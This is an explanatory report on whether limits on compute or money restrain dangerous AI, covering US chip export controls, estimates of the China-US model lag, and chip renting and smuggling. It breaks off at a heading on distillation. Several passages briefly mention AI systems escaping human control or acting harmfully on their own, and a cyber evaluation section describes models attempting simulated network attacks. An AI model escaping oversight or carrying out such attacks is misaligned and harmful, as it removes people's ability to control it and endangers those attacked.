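# Do limits on computing power or money restrain dangerous AI?

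## The claim that scarcity restrains dangerous AI

Companies need enormous amounts of computing power ("compute") to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and more to run it for users. Since 2022 the United States has used this dependence against China by requiring a government licence for sales of advanced AI chips there. Other proposals would legally limit the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Both measures rest on the assumption that an actor short of chips, or of the money to buy them, will build and deploy fewer dangerous systems. That is plausible, but it combines several claims about how developers, armies and states respond to a shortage, and some of them could be true while others are false.

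Governments and companies also mean different things by danger. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, said in its chip rule that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems, run calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. The concern is that a hostile state will use a capable system that it can control. The White House took the same position in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which calls denying adversaries advanced computing "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security" (quoted in Defense One, 2025).

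Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also worries about systems that nobody controls. In a September 2026 essay, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed chip restrictions on China. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

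Compute attracts regulators because it is physical. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas restricting access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder. Engineers can also count the operations used in training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists these properties and adds that a small number of companies dominate key steps in making the chips. The European Union's AI Act uses the number of operations to decide which models carry certain duties, but it allows the training to go ahead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that these duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, apply to general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train (a FLOP is one arithmetic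 operation on a computer).

### What compute buys

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) presents an economic model of AI development under rivalry. The model counts chips, data centres and electricity together as compute and divides its uses into serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means running finished models, known as inference. Capability research includes the large training runs that build stronger models and the many smaller experiments done first to find which methods deserve a large run. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm. All three use the same chips, so chip time used for customers is unavailable for research. In Gan's illustrative scenario of full-speed development, capability research takes 50 per cent of compute, safety research 5 per cent and serving customers 45 per cent.

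Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). Serving millions of people at once still takes a great many chips, but a small group that wants one working copy needs only a few.

Chips, electricity and money can each run short. A country may have spare power stations but be unable to buy the best chips, a company may have chips on order but no grid connection, and a start-up may have access to both but be unable to pay for them. Only the scarcest of these limits a developer at a given time, so an electricity cap doesn't slow a developer that has more power than its chips can use. A limit is binding when it changes what its target does, and many limits that look severe are not binding.

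### Effective compute

Physical compute is only part of the calculation, because better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a leading company can use 10^26 FLOP on a training run and a rival can use 10^25. Suppose also that better methods triple both companies' efficiency each year and that neither gets new chips. Measured at today's efficiency, the rival's runs are equivalent to 3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 9 × 10^25 after two, and they match the leader's present runs after about 25 months. By then the leader's runs are equivalent to 10^27 FLOP. The rival is still behind by a factor of ten, but after a delay of about two years it has reached the capability that originally worried people.

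The threefold rate comes from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind. They estimate that each year compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, investment in hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in effective compute. On these figures, an actor whose physical compute stopped growing would still triple its effective compute each year.

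Scarce compute may also slow the search for better methods, because that search takes compute too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the compute that developers spend on experiments. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. In the model, if growth in research compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves as well. Under OpenAI's own spending forecast, compute growth slows from about 2028. The model then projects that agents able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 per cent reliability, the projected delay is seven years.

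Those are big delays, given that growth only slows. They depend on an assumption the three researchers state openly, that compute, not the labour of human or AI researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Events in 2026 cast some doubt on this assumption. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But AI systems that do research run on chips, so a developer that replaces people with them still needs compute.

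Efficiency gains also vary with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain that could be only 20-fold for a run of 10^16 FLOP. That run is a billionth the size of the rival's in the example above, so the finding matters more to a hobbyist than to a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute.

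### From a limit to less danger

Scarcity restrains dangerous AI only if the limit leaves developers with less computing power or money than they would otherwise use, the shortage slows progress in capability, and slower progress lowers risk. Each step needs its own evidence. Showing that a company received fewer chips doesn't prove that its models fell behind, and a company whose models fell behind may still be dangerous.

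Even when a limit constrains a developer, its progress may not slow in proportion. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. By the same rule, a developer with a tenth of the leader's research compute would progress at nearly a third of the leader's speed, even without borrowing anything from the leader.

The step from slower capability to lower risk is the easiest to take for granted. Gan writes the chance of a catastrophe in any month, given that none has happened yet, roughly as follows:

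hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)

State hazard comes from running models at a given level of capability, and it accumulates for as long as they stay in use. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model, which may behave in ways its makers have never seen. It depends on how much capability they add, regardless of how long they take. If development slows and nobody learns anything about safety in the extra months, the total step hazard stays the same but the state hazard accumulates for longer, so total risk rises.

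Delay helps in this model only because safety knowledge keeps growing in the meantime. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Gan chose the numbers to fit a scenario, so the 36 per cent is not a forecast, but the reason delay helps doesn't depend on that figure.

The claim also depends on which risk scarcity is supposed to reduce. During development, a model may escape control in training or testing, or thieves may copy it. After deployment, people may use the model for cyberattacks or weapons design, or it may act harmfully on its own. Conflict between states is another risk, and it can grow even if no one's models improve.

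A shortage of training compute mainly limits development. It limits deployment only by preventing dangerous models from existing, because, as Barnett notes, anyone who has a file of a model's parameters can easily copy it. For the top published models, that file is about a terabyte. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model would cost far less than containing one afterwards.

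### Where the chain can break

The simplest way for a limit on computing power to fail is for companies to get that power from another source. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips appear to have rented time on them in Southeast Asian data centres, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports. A US rule of November 2026 now requires licences for chips that give Chinese companies large amounts of such remote access, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). While such a route stays open, the limit may raise the price of computing power without reducing how much companies can get.

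An actor held back by limited computing power or money can make up for it with better methods, including methods that others invented. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind the leader gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. This figure follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it directly.

A developer with less compute must also decide what to cut, and safety research is easy to cut. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an early race model by Armstrong and colleagues in which firms give up safety to improve their chance of finishing first, which pushes their competitors to do the same. The winner's probability of avoiding disaster equals the level of safety it kept. In Gan's equations, if a developer drops its 5 per cent safety share to zero, safety knowledge grows half as fast, and a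 year of learning leaves about 60 per cent of the later hazard in place instead of 36.

Scarcity may push an actor towards something cheaper and more dangerous. A company without the chips to serve many customers might publish its model for others to run, and anyone could then remove the safeguards. An army short of soldiers might buy autonomous weapons that need far less than a frontier model. In both cases, progress in frontier capability could slow as intended while the risk from deployment rose.

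Finally, a limit can provoke the rival it targets. Taking away a state's chips reduces its means to build AI but doesn't weaken its motives, and may strengthen them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. Their choices depend on the leader's capability advantage, the size of the winner's prize, the cost of losing control of a superintelligent system, and uncertainty about the outcome. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, describes a model with the same ingredients from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader pauses while the laggard races, and the laggard stops because it comes to fear catastrophe more, not because it has fewer chips. The result depends on assumed payoffs, and real governments may behave otherwise, but it gives some reason to doubt that a chip shortage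 would make a rival cautious.

### Kinds of limit and kinds of effect

Whether an actor cooperates with a limit depends largely on who imposes it. When a rival withholds the resource, as with the American chip controls, the target has a strong incentive to look for a way around the limit.

An agreed cap applies to parties that have accepted it, though each may be tempted to cheat. In Barnett's version, states ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large clusters into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and check that the other states comply.

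A developer can pause voluntarily without a treaty, and can also end the pause itself. Anthropic announced a small pause on 30 November 2026, delaying the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks. In the same announcement, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development in general "infeasible and undesirable".

Ordinary market scarcity arises when chips sell out or investors will not fund the next data centre. The slowdown in OpenAI's spending forecast is an example. Nobody directs this scarcity at dangerous work, so the buyer decides what to cut.

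Any of these limits may delay dangerous AI, put a ceiling on its capability or only make it more expensive, and people easily mistake one effect for another. A cap on training compute, for example, limits the number of operations used in training, but capability can keep rising under it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that needs ten times the permitted compute today would need no more than the cap allows in about seven months to a little over two years. This is why Barnett would restrict some research as well as large training runs. A higher cost deters a buyer who expects a modest profit much more than a government that thinks its security is at stake.

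### What "reliably" would require

To restrain dangerous AI reliably, a limit on computing power or money would have to constrain the developers most likely to build dangerous systems, and keep constraining them while they looked for substitutes. Having once slowed a developer who made little effort to get around it would not be enough. Testing a limit requires comparing what developers did with what they would have done without it, which is hard to observe.

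Limits would also have to reduce the total danger, including the danger from actors who face no limit. In Gan's scenario, some domestic rules that slow the leader reduce the leader's probability of catastrophe but raise the world's, because the follower keeps racing and can catch up when both have highly capable systems.

Someone also has to use the time that a slowdown provides. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. Adler wanted all the leading companies to pace themselves predictably and verifiably, and to spend the extra time on preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

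How much time is enough depends on what it is for. Amodei described Anthropic's six weeks as substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is a real concession compared with those leads, but Amodei hopes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is only about a tenth of one year.

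## How far chip export controls have set back Chinese developers

American controls on chip sales to China are the best real-world test so far of whether scarce compute holds AI developers back. For four years they have restricted capable companies that badly want to compete. Several groups now measure how far behind those companies are, and most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models between two and eight months behind the best American ones. It is much harder to work out how much of that delay the controls caused.

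### Four years of changing rules

The United States had restricted some chipmaking equipment for years, but in October 2022 it targeted China's AI industry directly. Officials had noticed that larger training runs produced better models, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). They restricted both AI chips, which came mostly from American firms such as Nvidia, and the machines for making them. They later tightened the rules several times.

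None of this cut China off completely. Nvidia made weaker chips for the Chinese market, and China reportedly imported about a million of them legally in 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of one of these, the H20, which Chinese companies preferred for running their models. It then scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's attempt to restrict access to American chips far more widely. About three months after stopping H20 sales, it let Nvidia resume them, according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial", which seems fair.

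The biggest loosening came in the winter of 2025–26. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security formalised a decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, though still short of Nvidia's best. Tang and Tran (2026) set out the terms in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Officials would judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. Sellers had to find out who would use the chips, including remote users. The chips had to pass through an American testing laboratory so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. Some researchers estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were likely to make that year.

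Beijing then reportedly approved imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips under a "70:30" ratio, and cautioned companies against buying foreign chips unless they had to. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, take this as a sign that China isn't racing flat out towards human-level AI, since a country doing so would take the better chip. Tang and Tran think Beijing may be using imports as a stopgap while its own production grows. Chip shortages at Chinese companies in 2026 may therefore be due to Beijing's restrictions as well as US export controls.

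### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lag between two models is how much earlier the leader reached the follower's score. On this index, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

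The scores have sizeable error bars. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 145, with a range of 143 to 147. OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year, scores 147, with a range of 144 to 149. The two models may be equally capable or o3 may be clearly ahead, so a lag calculated from two such scores could easily be wrong by a few months.

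CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models alarmed investors in early 2025. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has a capability θ and every task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

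p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its published scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The American model closest in score to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

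DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI found V4 within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers have particular reason to do well on public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, partly because scores affect share prices and help to raise money.

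CAISI finalized its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, which makes its findings more credible. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls and presumably wants them to look effective.

Most of the other figures for 2026 are smaller. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by four months on average. Most of the top open-weight models are Chinese, so this is roughly the gap between the two countries. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, got 4.4 months by comparing the length of task that each kind of model can complete.

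*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

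How far behind Chinese developers appear to be depends a lot on when the gap is measured, because a developer that releases one excellent model and then nothing falls another day behind every day. Kimi hadn't got any worse, but 29 days had passed without a stronger open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world that month and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

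The gap looks even smaller in percentages. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. But scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so a difference of a couple of points can hide a large difference on harder work. For example, DeepSeek V4 was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind it on PortBench.

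Changing the test can also widen the measured gap. In early September 2026, the best open model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. New American models account for part of the increase in the gap, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models did worse.

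Even a single index can make the lag look shorter or longer. Epoch AI found a four-month lag for 2026, along with an average gap of eight points. OpenAI took eight months to gain about that many points, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These estimates all leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the real lag is probably longer.

### A tenfold gap in spending

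The lag looks surprisingly short given the difference in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The gap may be smaller for the best-equipped Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, which has a large cloud business.

Individual training runs differ by similar amounts. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its guess for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 16 times as much, and GPT-5 scored five points higher on the index. Its guess for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, is around 120 times as much, and Grok 4 scored only two points higher, so a developer can evidently use far more compute for little gain. Epoch suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size.

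Some rough arithmetic shows how odd the short lag is. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If so, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods should be about where the leader was a year ago. More generally:

leader's effective compute ÷ follower's effective compute = 10^(lag in months ÷ 12)

If the best Chinese developers are four months behind, the leaders have 2.2 times their effective compute. The ratio is 3.8 for a lag of seven months and 4.6 for eight. On these figures, the Chinese developers have between a fifth and a half of the leaders' effective compute, much more than a tenfold gap in spending would suggest. These ratios are rough, because the growth rate is only an estimate and benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of effective compute. Still, Chinese developers seem to be making up for much of the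 spending gap, and the obvious candidate explanations are rented chips and lessons learned from American models.

Epoch AI's essay suggests that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the overall compute gap probably hasn't changed much either. It calls this a weak guess, because good data on total compute budgets don't exist. It also predicts that the capability gap won't narrow much over the next two or three years, as American companies open data centres that Chinese companies cannot match. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening.

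### Good models, not enough chips to run them

The shortage is easier to see after training, when companies have to run their models for users. Moonshot's Kimi K2 topped the leaderboards in July 2025, and a few days later the company publicly acknowledged users' complaints that it was very slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed its next model to avoid the same embarrassment. Earlier that year, it had restricted outside software's access to its R1 model, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand.

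Mint argued at the time that the best-funded Chinese companies were still launching training runs about as large as their Western peers', and that the main bottleneck was inference. The claim about training is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimates, but the claim about inference holds up. The H20 was the preferred chip for inference, and the slowdowns came while Nvidia couldn't sell it. Alibaba, which could fall back on its own cloud, was less affected.

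Chinese developers ran short of computing capacity again in 2026. After launching Kimi K3, Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity, and Zhipu raised its prices several times as its computing bills grew, according to The Business Times' *中国人工智能迎头赶上，迫使硅谷降价*. These episodes don't prove that export controls were to blame, since a company with a sudden hit can run out of capacity in any country, but the controls surely make it harder to buy more.

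AI Frontiers, however, cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be sitting unused. Many were in data centres that state-owned firms ran badly or that were too unstable to serve models at scale. If that is even half right, Moonshot and DeepSeek were short of chips while many others in China sat idle, and some of the shortage came from who owned the chips.

This kind of shortage could reduce misuse through a company's own service, but it does little to restrain a small group running its own copy of a model.

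### Did the controls cause the lag?

Some evidence suggests that the controls have set Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money "has never been the problem for us" and that the bans on advanced chips were. Qian, in the December 2026 essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, also considers the supply of advanced chips and memory the binding constraint, since China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Compute shortages also leave Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas, which matters because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI. Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases since Washington moved in November 2026 to restrict Chinese use of overseas data centres.

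Graylin and Rosenwasser argue instead that three years of escalating restrictions did not create a durable gap, and that the gap narrowed. They suspect that the controls sped this up by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. AI Frontiers had reached a milder conclusion in July 2025, that chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models.

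The narrowing gap counts against predictions that chip controls would keep China years behind, but it doesn't show that the controls had no effect. Chinese developers may have gained on American ones even faster without them. Showing that the controls helped China would also require evidence that Chinese companies would have neglected efficiency if they had had plenty of chips, but American companies have far more chips and still work hard on efficiency.

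Both critics and supporters of the controls cite DeepSeek. Critics point to R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Chatham House credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and the use of synthetic data. Supporters point to Liang's complaints about chips, the rationed access to R1, and the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for V4. DeepSeek achieved a great deal with the chips it had, but a larger supply would probably have helped it achieve more.

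Chinese and American developers also differ in funding and staff, not only in chips. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed figure for China, though the Chinese figure leaves out a lot of state money. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, according to Qian. Without the export controls, Chinese companies would still have had less money to spend on chips and fewer people to use them.

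Companies that can buy any chip they like also trail the leaders. Amazon, one of the richest technology companies, released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's count, Ergo was 175 days behind at release, nearly three times the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The comparison is loose because Amazon may have other priorities, but it suggests that a lag of several months is normal for a developer outside the top few, with or without export controls.

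In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) attribute the lag mainly to the time ideas take to spread, rather than to chips. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. Each began when a leading company found a new approach and jumped ahead, and the gap closed as others worked out what it had done and copied it. The time open models took to catch up with the first closed one halved from each era to the next. Fewer chips could still slow the copying, since it requires experiments that need computing power.

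No one can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls. Epoch's series starts in 2023, after the first big round of controls, so it can't show a before-and-after comparison. For chipmaking, AI Frontiers can reason forward from a definite event, the sale of an advanced machine that Dutch authorities blocked in 2019, but there is no such starting point for Chinese models. Allowing H200 sales could have come close to an experiment, by removing much of the limit and showing whether the lag shrank, but Beijing's restrictions on buying the chips prevented that test.

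The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, and the serving problems are the clearest sign of this. The measured lag of seven or eight months doesn't show by how much, so attributing all of it to the controls is a guess. The lag may overstate their effect, because Chinese companies would probably have trailed somewhat anyway. It may also understate it, since with unlimited chips one of those companies might be in the lead by now.

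### What a few months are worth

Even if the controls do delay Chinese developers by several months, the same capabilities still arrive in China. Tests of cyber skills show how far one Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the best American ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of its target. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

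So Kimi K3 was well behind, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts at the network. In earlier tests, only four publicly released closed models had done that. The simulated network had no active defenders, which made it easier to attack than a real one. GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model only a month older, had averaged 11 steps.

Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, and the public versions keep them on. For cyberattacks, the lag that matters is therefore the time between a company having a dangerous capability behind some safeguards and anyone being able to use that capability without many safeguards.

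That period seems to be short and getting shorter. The British institute AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier on cyber skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a slightly longer lag for Zhipu's later GLM-5.3. AISI warns that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Four months is enough to find and fix some serious flaws with the help of the leading models, but a hospital or water company that takes a year to update its software would need longer.

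Holding back China does less to reduce the danger that AI systems escape human control. American companies reach each new level of capability first, and export controls don't slow them. A Chinese lag reduces this danger mainly if it persuades the Americans that they can slow down without being overtaken. Amodei has argued that they can slow down only by as much as their lead.

A bigger American lead would leave more room to slow down, but there is little sign that anyone would use it. On a trip to Washington, Qian repeatedly heard that tighter chip controls would make the United States comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

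## Renting, smuggling and copying models as ways round a shortage

Chinese AI developers have stayed within months of American companies that spend about ten times as much on computing power, partly because the export controls left gaps. Chinese companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and some buy smuggled ones. They also copy American models by training their own on those models' answers, which lets them reach a given level of capability with less compute. Late in 2026 the US government moved to restrict renting, while American AI companies were making copying harder. Reports from Chinese developers since then give the first hints of what happens when both become difficult.

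### Renting chips abroad

A company in Beijing can send its code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on Nvidia chips there and download the result. This lets it use chips it is not allowed to buy, without bringing any into China.

For years American officials mostly left the renting of computing power alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 the bureau restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. The rule didn't specify whether this covered selling such a company computing time on the chips, as The National Law Review points out. People built data centres in Southeast Asia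 to serve Chinese customers. BIS now says that the rule did cover such sales, and that they have been violations since 2023.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suspects that Washington left the gap because it kept business with American cloud companies, let officials see some of what Chinese companies were doing, and preserved a supply that the United States could threaten to cut off later. The visibility also matters for safety, because the owner of a rented chip can at least find out who is using it and switch it off, which US officials can't do with a chip in China.

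Researchers measure this trade in H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which has needed a licence for export to China since 2022, and add up the results. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated rented capacity in April 2026 at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That was more than a third of China's estimated total of 2.8 million.

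The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, but out of a total of 4.6 million, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. Hindustan Times reports that, by the institute's estimate, remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered its own estimate of the rented share to about a fifth of the total, but raised its estimate of the quantity slightly to 1.2 million. The estimates therefore roughly agree on how much compute Chinese companies rent, and differ mainly on how much other compute they have.

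All of these counts are uncertain. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's AI compute by over 60 per cent.

Renting matters more for the best models than its overall share suggests, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that renting supplies a third of the capacity suited to training the most advanced models. Chinese companies now appear able to do large-scale training on distant rented machines, which ChinaTalk doubted in April. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI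 model development*. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that four Chinese developers trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they can get only by renting or smuggling.

A developer that rents chips can lose access to them when a foreign government changes a rule, whereas one that bought the same chips in 2023 still has them. The Institute for Progress forecast that China's rented capacity would reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, almost a third of the country's total.

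### Smuggled chips

Smuggling lets buyers in China own hardware that the United States won't let them buy, and nobody can cut off their access afterwards. The largest prosecution so far involves the American server maker Supermicro. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was passing them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors state outright only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, but Epoch infers from other passages that at least half of the chips did.

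Epoch estimated how much computing power has been smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, subtracted some for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up the result to account for smuggling that police and journalists miss. That gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each sells, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is roughly a third of China's compute, excluding what it rents abroad.

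That range is wide because the evidence is limited. The public allegations come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from two cases, Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could find the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Missing chips may have gone somewhere other than China, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. Nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch's central guess is a quarter, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

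Trade statistics provide a separate check on estimates of chip smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling, but a sixfold gap is rare.

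Smuggling also appears to have grown as the controls tightened. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, perhaps a tenth of the training compute the country acquired that year. Epoch estimates that the volume tripled in 2025, from 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000, and attributes part of the increase to Washington's halt to H20 sales that April. Chinese buyers who could no longer get the H20 legally had more reason to pay smugglers. The chips they sought most were Blackwells, which are far more powerful than the H20, so the tighter limit led to better chips, at least for those buyers.

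Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Many dealers sell dozens or hundreds at a time, but a leading training run needs tens of thousands working together. Nvidia won't repair a smuggled cluster, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well anyone else can. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia also announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, which should make smuggling riskier. Smuggling therefore makes a ban work more like a heavy tax, which a well-funded developer or an army can pay more easily than a start-up can.

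### How distillation saves compute

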